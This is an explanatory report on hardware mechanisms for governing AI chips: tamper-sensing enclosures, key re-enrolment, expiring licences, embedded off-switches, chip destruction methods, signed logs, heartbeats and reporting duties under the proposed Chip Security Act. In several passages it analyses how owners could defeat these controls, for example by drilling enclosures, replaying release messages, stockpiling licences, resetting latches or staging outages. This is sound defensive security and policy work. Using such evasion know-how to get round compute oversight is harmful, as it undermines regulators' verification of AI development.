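Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several of them. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide always cut at least one conductor in each layer. They calculate that this spoils at least 23 of the 128 values, which removes about 80 bits of the secret. In one test, 47 values changed enough to be read wrongly. To measure this damage, the researchers had to switch off the check for broken conductors, which would have detected the attack first. A 0.1-millimeter drill might pass between the conductors, but they considered a hole that narrow to be of little practical use.

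#### Telling heat from a drill

The capacitances also change with temperature, so the device has to correct some errors to start reliably. If it corrects too many, it will also correct the errors caused by drilling. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) uses measurements from the same covers. Heating a cover from 20°C to 60°C shifted most values by up to 700 units and one by up to 1,500. Immler and colleagues count a value as destroyed when drilling shifts it by 500, so a single value is not enough to tell a warm cover from a damaged one.

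Garb and colleagues' solution is a wiretap code, an error-correcting code that a reader with few errors can decode but that gives almost no information to a reader with many. Warming an intact cover causes few errors, so the code still works, but drilling through the cover causes many. In simulations, an attacker who had drilled through faced a task as hard as guessing a 100-bit key.

Modern systems usually aim for 128 bits. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated that this would take at least 459 measured values in one practical scenario, more than three times the number on the cover. They also showed that 1,400 values would be enough if an attacker who reads the digitized values loses 18% of them, the same share as 23 out of 128. Future enclosures will therefore need many more measuring points or have to accept less security.

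#### Other limits

Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving a key from an enclosure might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Garb and colleagues report measuring the whole cover in 50 milliseconds, before any error correction, which is still at least 50 times as long as the sub-millisecond erasure in IBM's card. The delay does no harm when the device is off, because there is no key to steal. Once the device is running, the key and the decrypted data are in its memory, and only a fast alarm can protect them. A device with a PUF therefore still needs zeroization, even though it doesn't need a battery.

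An attacker might also use a fine probe or a laser to read the key as it passes along the chip's wires. Petrie and Aarne point out that a PUF that can generate many different keys does not solve this problem, because decrypting the same stored data requires the same key every time. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

Heat could be a particular problem on accelerators, which can run at 85°C, because the temperature tests on the covers stopped at 60°C. The cover would sit some distance from the hottest parts, but it would still need testing at the temperatures it reaches.

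### Re-enrolment: giving an erased chip new keys

IBM handles an erased card by replacing it. Replacing accelerators would be expensive, especially if many erasures are accidental, so operators will want a way to return undamaged chips to service. No accelerator maker appears to have published a procedure for re-enrolling governed chips. The closest guide is how a new chip would get its keys.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists anywhere else. The public key goes into a registry, where anyone can look it up to check the chip's signatures. Re-enrolment could follow the same pattern:

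1. The registry marks the old public key as invalid from the time of the tamper event, in case the intruder copied the private key before the chip erased it.
2. Inspectors confirm the chip's identity and examine the enclosure, the circuit board and the firmware for changes.
3. The chip generates a new key pair while the inspectors watch.
4. The inspectors enter the new public key in the registry, along with a note that the chip has lost its keys before.

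If the chip's key came from a damaged enclosure, it would need a new enclosure before the third step.

The choice of inspector depends on who has to trust the result. For a domestic licensing scheme, the manufacturer or a regulator could inspect the chips. In a treaty, the parties may not trust a manufacturer based in one of their countries. For new chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can check that the tables match. Re-enrolment would need the same arrangement, with an inspector from each party present. If one party could add keys alone, it could register a key kept on an ordinary computer and use that key to sign false certificates without a governed chip.

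### Why cheap recovery helps an intruder

An owner could open a chip, let it erase its keys, alter the hardware, repair the enclosure and then claim that heat set off a false alarm. If the inspectors miss the change, they will give the altered chip a new, valid key. This is better for the owner than stealing the old key, which the registry would have cancelled. The inspection therefore has to be at least as hard to fool as the sensors.

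That may be difficult. O'Gara and colleagues observe that greater chip complexity makes it harder for attackers to locate the right circuit to alter, but also harder for defenders to spot a hidden change. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Inspectors could make the same comparison for a sample of the chips that owners send in for new keys.

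Even a weak inspection can deter a covert adversary who needs many chips. Suppose inspectors detect only 20% of altered chips and each inspection is independent. An owner who submits one altered chip has an 80% chance of getting it back with a new key, but an owner who submits ten has only about an 11% chance of getting them all through. A single discovery could expose the scheme. But the inspections may not be independent. If the inspectors' equipment cannot detect the type of alteration used, all ten chips will pass.

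Easy re-enrolment also lets attackers practice. Immler and colleagues expect an intruder to need more than one device to work out an attack before carrying it out. An owner who can quickly get new keys for an erased chip can try again with the same hardware, learning each time what set off the sensors. The registry could make this harder by limiting how often each chip can be re-enrolled and flagging owners whose chips lose their keys unusually often.

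## Disabling the chip: reversible halts, expiring licences and permanent destruction

A chip may still be able to compute after erasing its keys, and disabling it removes that ability. The options for disabling a chip differ mainly in what it takes to make it work again.

| Response | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-clearing halt | A sensor reading outside its limits | A normal reading |
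| Locked halt | A tamper event | A signed release from an authorized party |
| Lapse | A licence runs out | A new licence |
| Loss of start-up data | A tamper event | Restoring the data, for anyone who has a copy |
| Physical destruction | A tamper event | Nothing |

The fourth row includes erasing a start-up key. For early systems, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the flexHEG proposal, suggests the cruder stopgap of wiping the boot ROM, the memory that holds the first program a chip runs.

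### Reversible halts

The soft tamper response in IBM's cards is a self-clearing halt. This suits brief overheating, but an intruder can end the halt by letting the device cool down. A locked halt is safer if a governed chip detects something more suspicious, such as its removal from the server.

A locked halt must stop the work in a way the owner cannot bypass. In the version of flexHEG where all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, that processor could stop the accelerator by blocking them. It would also have to record the halt in permanent memory, or the owner could clear it by switching the power off and on.

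The release message has to be hard to forge or reuse. The chip can generate a random number for each halt and accept only a signed release containing that number. Without the number, an owner could record one genuine release and replay it after every later halt.

The simplest way to halt AI chips is to unplug them, which needs no special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging a whole data center, which outsiders could confirm from its power draw, from what they know about its backup generators, or perhaps by thermal imaging. This would also stop any unrelated work in the building, such as a hospital's records system. Operators could instead unplug only the AI servers, and cameras or inspectors could confirm it. Unplugging depends on the owner's cooperation, so it suits an agreed pause better than a response to tampering.

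All these halts leave the hardware intact, so an attacker can take as long as necessary to defeat the halting circuit and will then have a working accelerator.

### Offline licensing

A chip can also be designed to stop by default. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the American security think tank CNAS, proposed "operating licenses" for data-center AI chips. A security module on each chip would block it from running without a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The research organization RAND described a similar mechanism that same month and called it offline licensing.

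Ansari notes that the idea resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that keeps some processor features locked until the customer has a licence for them. But a company that sells locked features can tolerate a few customers breaking the lock, while an export control may have to withstand a well-funded smuggler.

The first detailed design came from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, and was meant to be simple enough for a firmware update. It works as follows:

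1. The regulator signs a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor.
2. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence in its memory. It checks the signature and the identity number, and it accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
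4. The chip works normally while the allowance counts down.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and does no computing until it receives one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last almost eight days at an illustrative clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. Counting them also does not require identifying what kind of program the chip is running.

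The design needs firmware that the chip verifies at start-up, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and secure permanent memory. Public documents suggested that NVIDIA's H100 already had all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, that a more robust version would take six months, and that deployment was possible within a year.

The secure memory limits how many licences a chip can use. Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, switches that a chip can set only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one eFuse, a chip with 100 spare eFuses and a five-year life would need licences lasting at least 18 days. Restarts make this worse, because the chip loses the unused part of its licence when the power goes off. Longer licences would use fewer eFuses, but a regulator who wanted to halt the chip would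 have to wait longer. As an alternative, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a new random request at each start for the regulator to sign. The chip then doesn't need to remember old licences, but it has to exchange messages with the regulator every time it starts.

Owners could also stockpile licences to keep their chips running after a regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

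Firmware alone gives limited protection against physical attack. An owner might alter the wires that carry the cycle count, or disable the halt itself. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles offer some protection against smugglers, but less against a state.

O'Gara and colleagues would reserve offline licensing for less trusted owners or for situations where the risks of AI development justify it. So far, the industry has moved faster on checking where chips are. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-center GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes a tool that verifies the identity and location of GPUs but mentions no way to switch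 them off.

### Why an expired licence works without an alarm

A regulator cannot rely on sending a "stop" signal to a missing chip, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore concludes that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. A chip with an expiring licence needs a message to keep running, so blocking messages does not help the owner.

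A licence lapse is a passive response, so no sensor has to detect a drill and no circuit has to act within milliseconds. The mechanism also needs no battery, because a chip cannot compute without power, and in Petrie's design it has no allowance left when the power returns.

An expiring licence disables a stolen chip only after a delay. A chip stolen on the first day of an eight-day licence can keep working for eight days, and ten stockpiled licences would add 80 more. That could be enough time for a substantial training run. Expiry also doesn't protect secrets, since a thief can attack the keys or the model weights long before the licence ends.

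Licence expiry also does not stop an owner who has already disabled the counter, so the licence mechanism still needs protection against tampering. Tamper detection can also halt the chip before its licence expires. Petrie suggests that a chip keep several usage meters and discard its remaining allowance if their readings differ. An enclosure's sensors could trigger the same action. The chip would halt at once, and the regulator could restore it with a new licence if the alarm was false.

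### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's firmware design has a few critical points that an attacker could target. His later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the licence check across thousands of security blocks in the chip. Each block is a dead man's switch, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver lets go:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number. The chip collects these numbers from all its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the owner.
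3. The authorizer signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its own licence and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the piece of circuitry it controls.

That piece can be very simple, such as a switch that sends data left or right, as long as the chip cannot produce correct results without it.

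The random numbers prevent reuse of old licences. Each is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^25. The blocks verify signatures with a public key built into the circuit, so the main design stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to steal.

Redundancy is the main defense against physical attack. An attacker with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire circuits, would have to edit thousands of places without damaging the working logic beside them. If a chip had 10,000 blocks, the attacker had to bypass all of them, and each edit independently succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of unlocking the chip without a mistake would be about 1 in 22,000.

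The attacker's real odds could be much better. Some programs might avoid a blocked part of the chip, so the proposal calls for an audit to confirm that several blocks control every path. A flaw in the blocks' common design or a stolen signing key could also defeat them all at once.

The proposal mixes several types of block to limit shared flaws. One replaces random numbers with a counter, and another uses a different kind of cryptography with secret keys on the chip. A third uses no cryptography. Instead, the authorizer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. If the block uses about 100 licences in five years, an eavesdropper learns at most half of the secret. On average, the eavesdropper would then have to guess 25 of the next 50 bits, which have about 34 million possible combinations. With a one-second delay for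 each attempt, trying them all would take about a year for a single block.

The proposal is designed mainly to counter a secret, non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion, with resistance to an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A secure enclosure could be added, but it would bring back the cooling problem.

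Sending out the random numbers may be a problem for data centers that keep their most sensitive systems off the network. An operator might worry that someone could hide stolen data in those messages. The proposal estimates about 10 kilobytes of output per chip, but at 16 bytes per number, that covers only about 600 blocks. Covering 10,000 blocks would take 160 kilobytes.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, argues that the mechanism should work even when data can flow into a facility but not out. Petrie's original firmware design is closer to this, because a regulator that knows a chip's identity number can issue licences without receiving any more data from the chip. However, the regulator then cannot check for stockpiling.

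### When the licence issuer fails

Licensing makes every chip dependent on whoever signs the licences. If the connection to the signer fails for longer than a licence lasts, lawful users cannot use their chips until it returns. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If someone destroys every copy of the signing keys, the halt becomes permanent for every chip that depends on them. The proposal therefore calls for encrypted copies of the keys in several places.

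A thief who steals the keys can issue unlimited licences and keep the chips running. Requiring several parties to sign makes theft harder but increases the risk of an accidental shutdown. If five governments must all sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing or failing to answer. If one signature is enough, no single government can stop the chips, but a thief needs only one key. If three of the five must sign, the chips would keep running with two signatures missing, and a thief with two keys could not issue a licence. The choice of rule also affects whether states would accept such a switch.

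### What a chip can do without a licence

A chip whose licence has expired can slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes RAND's version of offline licensing, in which performance falls to 1% of normal. The owner of 100,000 expired chips would then have at most the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones. This is too little to train a leading model, but it may be enough to diagnose a fault or save unfinished work.

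*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a "baseline ruleset", a short list of uses that remain available whatever the licence issuer decides. It might allow any work on a small cluster if the chips can verify that the cluster's outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It might also allow programs that authorities have approved in advance, such as a popular model with its safeguards in place. Many chips that only run finished models could then operate without a licence.

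This limits the damage from a lost connection or an abusive regulator. However, the guarantee is only useful if the issuer cannot easily withdraw it, so mistakes in the baseline are hard to correct. For example, an approved model might turn out to be dangerous years later, when thousands of chips can still run it.

### Three ways to destroy a chip

Permanent disablement damages the chip or changes it in a way that nobody can reverse. Petrie and Aarne describe three options.

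| Method | Principle | Can it be added to existing accelerators? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess voltage | A surge damages critical circuits | Yes | Fairly simple circuitry, but a proposal |
| Antifuses | One-way switches change the chip's configuration | No | Common component, new use |
| Reactive material | Intense local heat destroys parts of the chip | Unclear, since the material sits on the chip's surface | Experimental |

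**Excess voltage.** The device stores electrical energy during normal operation and releases it into the chip after a tamper event. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good candidate for retrofitting because the main accelerator chip does not have to change. The stored energy could drain away if the owner unplugs the device for months before an attack, so the battery that powers the sensors would also have to maintain the charge.

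Unlike ordinary fuses, **antifuses** start disconnected, and a high voltage connects them irreversibly. Chips already use them to store small amounts of permanent data. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through an accelerator and make the chip work only while they are in a particular state. After a tamper event, the device would connect large numbers of them, permanently disabling the chip.

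Petrie and Aarne describe this method as highly effective, but the manufacturer has to build it in from the start, and it needs a source of high voltage when it is triggered. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that an attacker may be able to disable this source if it is outside the protected circuit. Dalrymple's version would bury fuses between layers that generate the keys to decrypt the chip's memory, so that one response disables the processor and makes its data unreadable.

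A **reactive material** could destroy the chip's structure, not just its electrical function. Petrie and Aarne give the example of nanothermite, which releases heat very quickly when an electrical pulse sets it off. They call this approach more experimental than the other two. It also adds a hazard for anyone who handles the device.

All three methods are hard to test, because a manufacturer cannot try the mechanism on a chip and then sell that chip, so it can only test samples that it is willing to destroy. If the mechanism disables all 300 chips in a random sample, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of the rest. But if an owner has 100,000 chips, a 1% failure rate could leave 1,000 of them usable. The tests would also have to cover cold, low power and other conditions that an attacker might choose.

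### Tests of explosive destruction

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) provides the most direct public evidence on physically destroying GPUs. Licensed specialists carried out the eight tests it covers, with permits and at a suitable facility. Four tests destroyed the chip, a fifth knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect.

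The results do not support the talk's claim that the method is ready for immediate deployment. They show that an explosion can destroy a GPU and that the outcome depends heavily on the setup. Eight tests spread across several setups are far too few to establish how reliable any one of them is. The tests also covered only the destruction, not the sensor and decision circuit that would have to trigger it at the right time and only then.

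Safety and transport rules are a further obstacle. According to the talk, an organization would need permits to store and handle the explosives, and the finished assemblies would need testing and classification before shipping. Staff would need training, and the operator would need a safe way to dispose of old hardware. The talk leaves for future work a sealed unit that people could handle and transport without a special licence.

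These objections are serious for a data center with tens of thousands of accelerators, where technicians regularly replace failed parts and a false alarm could injure someone. Excess voltage and antifuses don't require explosives, so they look like better candidates for wide deployment, even though they have less public test data.

### Should disablement be permanent?

The strongest reason for permanent destruction is that an overt adversary, such as a state that has left a treaty, can look for a way to restart chips that have merely halted. Dalrymple accepts that an owner can always cut a machine open, but says that a machine attacked this way "should fail bricked", meaning it should be useless afterwards.

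Permanent destruction also makes it expensive to practise an attack, because each failed attempt to get past the sensors destroys an accelerator. This matters less to a state with 100,000 chips, which could sacrifice a few hundred to learn how to get past the sensors on the rest.

The argument against permanent destruction is that every false alarm destroys a working chip. In the earlier example, where two sensors must agree and there is one false alarm per million chips per day, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 180 in five years. With a single sensor and one false alarm per thousand chips per day, the fleet would lose about 84% of its chips. If the chips halted instead, the same alarms would interrupt work, but most of the chips could return to service.

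Design errors could be worse than random false alarms because they can affect many chips at once. If a faulty firmware update halts 10,000 accelerators, the outage is expensive, but the operator can recover by installing a corrected version. If the update destroys the chips, they are permanently lost. This is a good reason to keep firmware out of the destructive circuit, as IBM does with key erasure, and to let only physical sensors trigger it.

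Destruction can also remove evidence. Inspectors can examine a halted chip's records and test its sensors. If the tamper response has damaged the memory that held those records, inspectors may be unable to tell an attack from a fault, and the owner of a chip destroyed by accident may be unable to prove that it was an accident.

A designer can reduce these drawbacks by reserving destruction for the least ambiguous events. Unusual heat might trigger a halt that clears itself, and removal from the server might trigger one that stays locked. The chip would destroy itself if its mesh broke and a second conductor in the same part of the wall confirmed the break. The licence would still expire, which would eventually stop a stolen chip even if its sensors had detected nothing, provided the thief had left the licence mechanism intact.

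## Recording and reporting: signed logs, missed heartbeats and inspections

A device that only reports tampering leaves the response to people. The evidence has to survive on the chip or be sent off-site, and then reach someone with the authority to act. There are several ways to deliver it, and the chip's owner can interfere with each of them.

| Route | Who reads it | How an owner could defeat it |
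|---|---|---|
| Latch, a circuit that stays set | Host software or an inspector | Reset it |
| Signed log | An auditor who receives a copy | Delete the newest entries |
| Alarm message | Whoever is listening on the network | Block it |
| Heartbeat | A verifier who expects it on schedule | Blame an outage, or sign with a stolen key |
| Seal | An inspector on site | Delay the visit, or forge the seal |

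### The intrusion latch on the IBM 4758

A latch stays in its new state after the event that changed it ends. The IBM 4758, a predecessor of the 4769, had one that customers could connect to the computer the card was installed in. A small connector normally closed a circuit between two pins on the card. IBM's February 2005 manual suggests replacing the connector with wiring that breaks when somebody opens the computer's covers. Breaking the circuit set the latch. The card erased nothing and kept working, but it returned an exception status in reply to most commands, so the software using it could detect that something had happened.

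An administrator can investigate an opened cover and then reset the latch with a command, which suits an ordinary customer whose technicians open servers for good reasons. But an owner under suspicion could also reset the latch after altering the hardware, and it would then show no sign that the cover had been opened. The card's low-battery warning is harder to clear, because the card still measures a low battery after a reset and the warning returns unless somebody has replaced it. The latch warning doesn't return in this way, since nothing measurable remains once the cover is closed.

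On a governed chip, resetting the latch should therefore either require a signed release from outside or be impossible. An eFuse would serve as a permanent latch. The chip would also have to include the latch's state in its signed messages, because an exception status reaches only programs on the owner's computer.

### Logs that show when someone has edited them

A log can record details that a latch cannot, such as the time, the sensor and the reading. The owner may control the storage, so the log needs a structure that exposes changes. A common method is to chain the entries together:

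1. The chip writes an entry, for example that the mesh's resistance rose above its limit at 14:03.
2. It adds a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text it was computed from.
3. It signs the hash of the newest entry with its attestation key.
4. It sends the signed hash and the number of entries to an outside verifier.

Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. Deleting the newest entries is easier to hide, because the shorter chain is still consistent. The verifier can detect this only if it already has the hash of a deleted entry or a higher entry count. If the chip sends its latest hash and count once a day, an owner could remove up to a day's entries without creating a mismatch. If the chip also kept a count in permanent memory that could only go up, an inspector could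 detect the deletion by comparing that count with the length of the log.

### Why a heartbeat is harder to suppress than an alarm

An owner who controls the network can discard an alarm, and the regulator then receives nothing, exactly as on a day when nothing happened.

Blocking a heartbeat leaves a visible gap, so an owner who wants to hide an intrusion has to supply a valid message. That requires either the chip's key or a chip that has not detected the breach of its enclosure.

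Like the release for a locked halt, the message must also be fresh, or the owner could replay an old one. Including the date prevents replay, but an owner who can speed up the chip's clock could collect a month of future heartbeats in an afternoon and then open the chip. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a design requirement for flexHEG. A verifier can avoid relying on the chip's clock by sending a new random number each day and accepting only a signature that covers it. The owner can't collect these signatures in advance because the chip needs each day's number to produce them.

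The heartbeat can also carry the latch's state, the newest log hash and the number of log entries. At 500 bytes each, daily heartbeats from 100,000 chips would total 50 megabytes a day. That is very little data, but the messages have to be sent out of the building, as do the random numbers for embedded off-switches.

A heartbeat does not reveal an attack that the sensors miss. It also fails if an intruder copies the attestation key. If the chip erases the key before an intruder can copy it, the heartbeats stop, no matter what the owner does to the network.

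Many GPUs already send regular reports, though about their location rather than tampering. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and estimates their locations from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The new requirement to use the tool applies to "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, and the tool is free, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The cloud provider installs the software itself, so a gap in its reports is as hard to interpret as any other missed report.

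### A daily heartbeat and an ordinary outage

A chip may stop responding because its owner is attacking it, but also because of a power cut, a broken switch, a repair or wear. In a data center with 10,000 governed chips, for example, each chip might send a heartbeat at noon every day by responding to a random number from the verifier. If a chip misses one heartbeat, the verifier asks the operator why. If it misses the next day's too, the verifier sends inspectors.

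- **Monday, 12:00.** All 10,000 chips answer.
- **Monday, 15:00.** Construction workers cut the site's only fiber-optic cable.
- **Tuesday, 12:00.** No chip answers. The operator tells the verifier about the cable.
- **Wednesday, 09:00.** The network company repairs it.
- **Wednesday, 12:00.** 9,988 chips answer and 12 do not.

The verifier has no heartbeat from the site for the 48 hours between Monday noon and Wednesday noon. Much of the evidence suggests an accident, since the whole site went silent at once and the network company can confirm the damage, but the owner could have arranged the cut as cover.

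The logs of the 9,988 chips can fill part of that gap if their sensors stayed on. They are good evidence only if nobody extracted the keys, since a thief could use them to sign a clean log. Inspectors could check for tampering by opening a random sample of the chips. If 100 had been altered, opening about 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as for testing destruction mechanisms, provided they recognized every altered chip they saw.

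At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, about three chips out of 10,000 would fail in two days. The twelve silent chips are well above that number, but one failed server can take eight accelerators offline together, which would leave four to explain. Inspectors can determine why they went silent by finding and examining all twelve.

The verifier can also work out how much the owner could have computed unseen. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in 48 hours. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The outage could therefore have hidden about 7% of a training run of that size, and hiding the whole run would take about 29 days of silence. Fifteen separate two-day outages would also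 be enough, so the verifier should add up each site's silent hours across outages.

More frequent heartbeats shorten only part of the time an intruder has before inspectors arrive. An intruder who starts just after a heartbeat has the full interval until the next one, the grace period and the inspectors' travel time. With a daily heartbeat, one day of grace and two days of travel, the total is four days. Hourly heartbeats would reduce it to three days and one hour. Cutting the grace period to an hour as well would save almost another day, but inspectors would then have to visit after every long network failure.

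### Sending the report before erasing the key

A chip should report tampering before it erases its attestation key. Otherwise it cannot sign the report, and the verifier receives nothing, just as it would if a cable were cut. But a chip with a broken mesh cannot wait for the verifier to acknowledge the report. A message to another continent and its reply can take more than a tenth of a second, while IBM's newer cards erase their secrets in under a millisecond.

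A designer could get around this by having the chip sign its tamper report in advance. After each heartbeat, the chip would prepare a report containing the verifier's latest random number and store it in memory that erasure does not touch, but that only the tamper circuit can read. When a sensor then detects a breach, the sequence would be:

1. The tamper circuit sets a permanent latch and starts a countdown of a fraction of a millisecond.
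2. It releases the prepared report to the network.
3. It erases the keys as soon as the report has gone out or the countdown ends.
4. If the chip still has power, it keeps resending the report.

The countdown prevents an attacker from delaying the erasure by jamming the network connection. The chip can resend the report without the key because the report is already signed. A report signed in advance cannot describe the event in detail, but the chip could prepare one for each type of alarm. Anyone who stole a prepared report could use it only to raise a false alarm.

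When a tamper event is milder, the chip has time to block access to its keys, sign a report with the actual readings, and wait for an answer before it does anything irreversible.

Like the lifetime operation counter, the latch and the log should sit outside the memory that the chip erases. After the erasure, inspectors can still check the log's older signatures with the public key. If the tamper response destroys the accelerator, the record must be on a separate component that the surge or heat will not reach. Copies that the verifier received earlier are safe in either case.

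### How nuclear inspectors handle a broken seal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the contents of a container and then seal it, so that on the next visit they can check the seal instead of measuring everything again. One long-used seal is a metal cap that encloses the ends of a wire loop. Inspectors photograph the unique marks inside the cap before using it, and check the marks against the photograph when they bring the cap back. Electronic seals record when someone opened the loop, and cameras monitor areas that seals cannot cover. Seals and cameras together maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge between visits.

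A broken seal or a failed camera interrupts that continuity without damaging the material or shutting down the plant. IAEA inspectors respond by asking the operator for an explanation and reviewing any other recordings. They then count the items, weigh them or measure their radiation, and compare the results with the state's accounts. If everything matches, they apply a new seal. If a discrepancy remains, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, and its Board of Governors can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council.

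Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state must also notify the agency without delay if containment changes unexpectedly in a way that would let someone remove nuclear material.

Re-measuring works less well for chips than for plutonium. If all the plutonium is still in the store, none of it is in a bomb, but a chip found in its rack with its enclosure intact could still have been used for a forbidden training run during the gap in monitoring. The nearest equivalent to weighing would be to compare the chip's lifetime count of operations with the work its owner declared.

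The IAEA's approach to timing carries over better. It has traditionally based its detection goals on how fast a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon, allowing about one month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. A regulator of AI chips could likewise decide how long a chip may go without reporting based on how long a forbidden training run would take, which was 29 days in the example above.

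### Ansari's case for the same standard

Ansari begins the argument for tamper-evident assurance by distinguishing three types of attacker. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack firmware and licence checks. Well-resourced groups outside government could also use physical methods, such as voltage glitches or measuring a chip's power use to infer its keys, but only on selected chips. States have laboratories that can cut and rewire individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

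The protection therefore only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for the first two types of adversary, but against a state it has to leave evidence that somebody can find later by inspecting the chips, cutting samples open to examine their layers, or noticing inconsistencies in a registry.

This approach is also likely to meet less political resistance and could be used sooner. The power to disable chips remotely would give a few chip-producing states leverage that importing countries are likely to resist. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a nuclear facility remotely. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and chip registries as near-term, well ahead of hardware off-switches. However, inspections take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

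The argument is less convincing for the danger from states that Ansari considers most serious, a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging. A chip that left the factory with a backdoor has an undamaged enclosure and a clean log, and its heartbeats arrive on time. Seals and sensors would not reveal the backdoor, because nobody tampered with the chip after they were in place, though cutting open samples might.

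### The Chip Security Act as a reporting regime

The United States is close to passing the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a law about reports on AI chips. It is meant to reveal when exported chips have gone to places where they are not allowed. The bill's wording on tampering has changed considerably since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the U.S. Congress on May 8, 2025.

Under that first version, anyone licensed or otherwise authorized to export the chips must "promptly report" to the Commerce Department if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to a different user, or has been the target of tampering or attempted tampering. Tampering includes efforts to disable or spoof the location check. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) contains the same duty. A later draft from the House Rules Committee (August 2025) keeps it but gives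 the department a year to set it up instead of 180 days.

The wording changed further in 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a variant in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Version | What must be reported | Who reports | How soon | Duty in place after enactment |
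|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Credible information about tampering or diversion | Export licence holders | "Promptly" | Within 180 days |
| August 2025 | The same | Export licence holders | "Promptly" | Within one year |
| March 2026 | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including evidence of tampering | Left to the Commerce Department's rule | After "reasonable time" to verify or repair | Within one year |
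| June 2026 | The same, if the department chooses to require it | Left to the rule | The same | Within one year, if at all |

The March version works like a heartbeat, in that a missing confirmation is itself a reason to report. Under the 2025 versions, an exporter has to report only what it learns, and it may never learn what a customer does in a private building. The "reasonable time" for checks and repairs is a grace period, but none of the versions sets a number of days.

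The June amendment provides for a final rule that "may include" a reporting requirement, where the March version has "includes", so the department could comply without requiring any tamper reports. The department would also have to ask the public which categories of people the requirement should cover.

The amendment also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The 2025 bill called for a study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, but the June list of study topics omits this. Exporters could satisfy the amendment with on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, or location signals. None of these needs a tamper sensor, so evidence of tampering would come mainly from people and software.

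Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the audits being only "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips or hide alterations, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits. The bill also lets the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, because a later treaty could use it for verification. The record would also help with tamper reports, since a warning about a missing chip is much easier to follow up if somebody knows where the chip was last.

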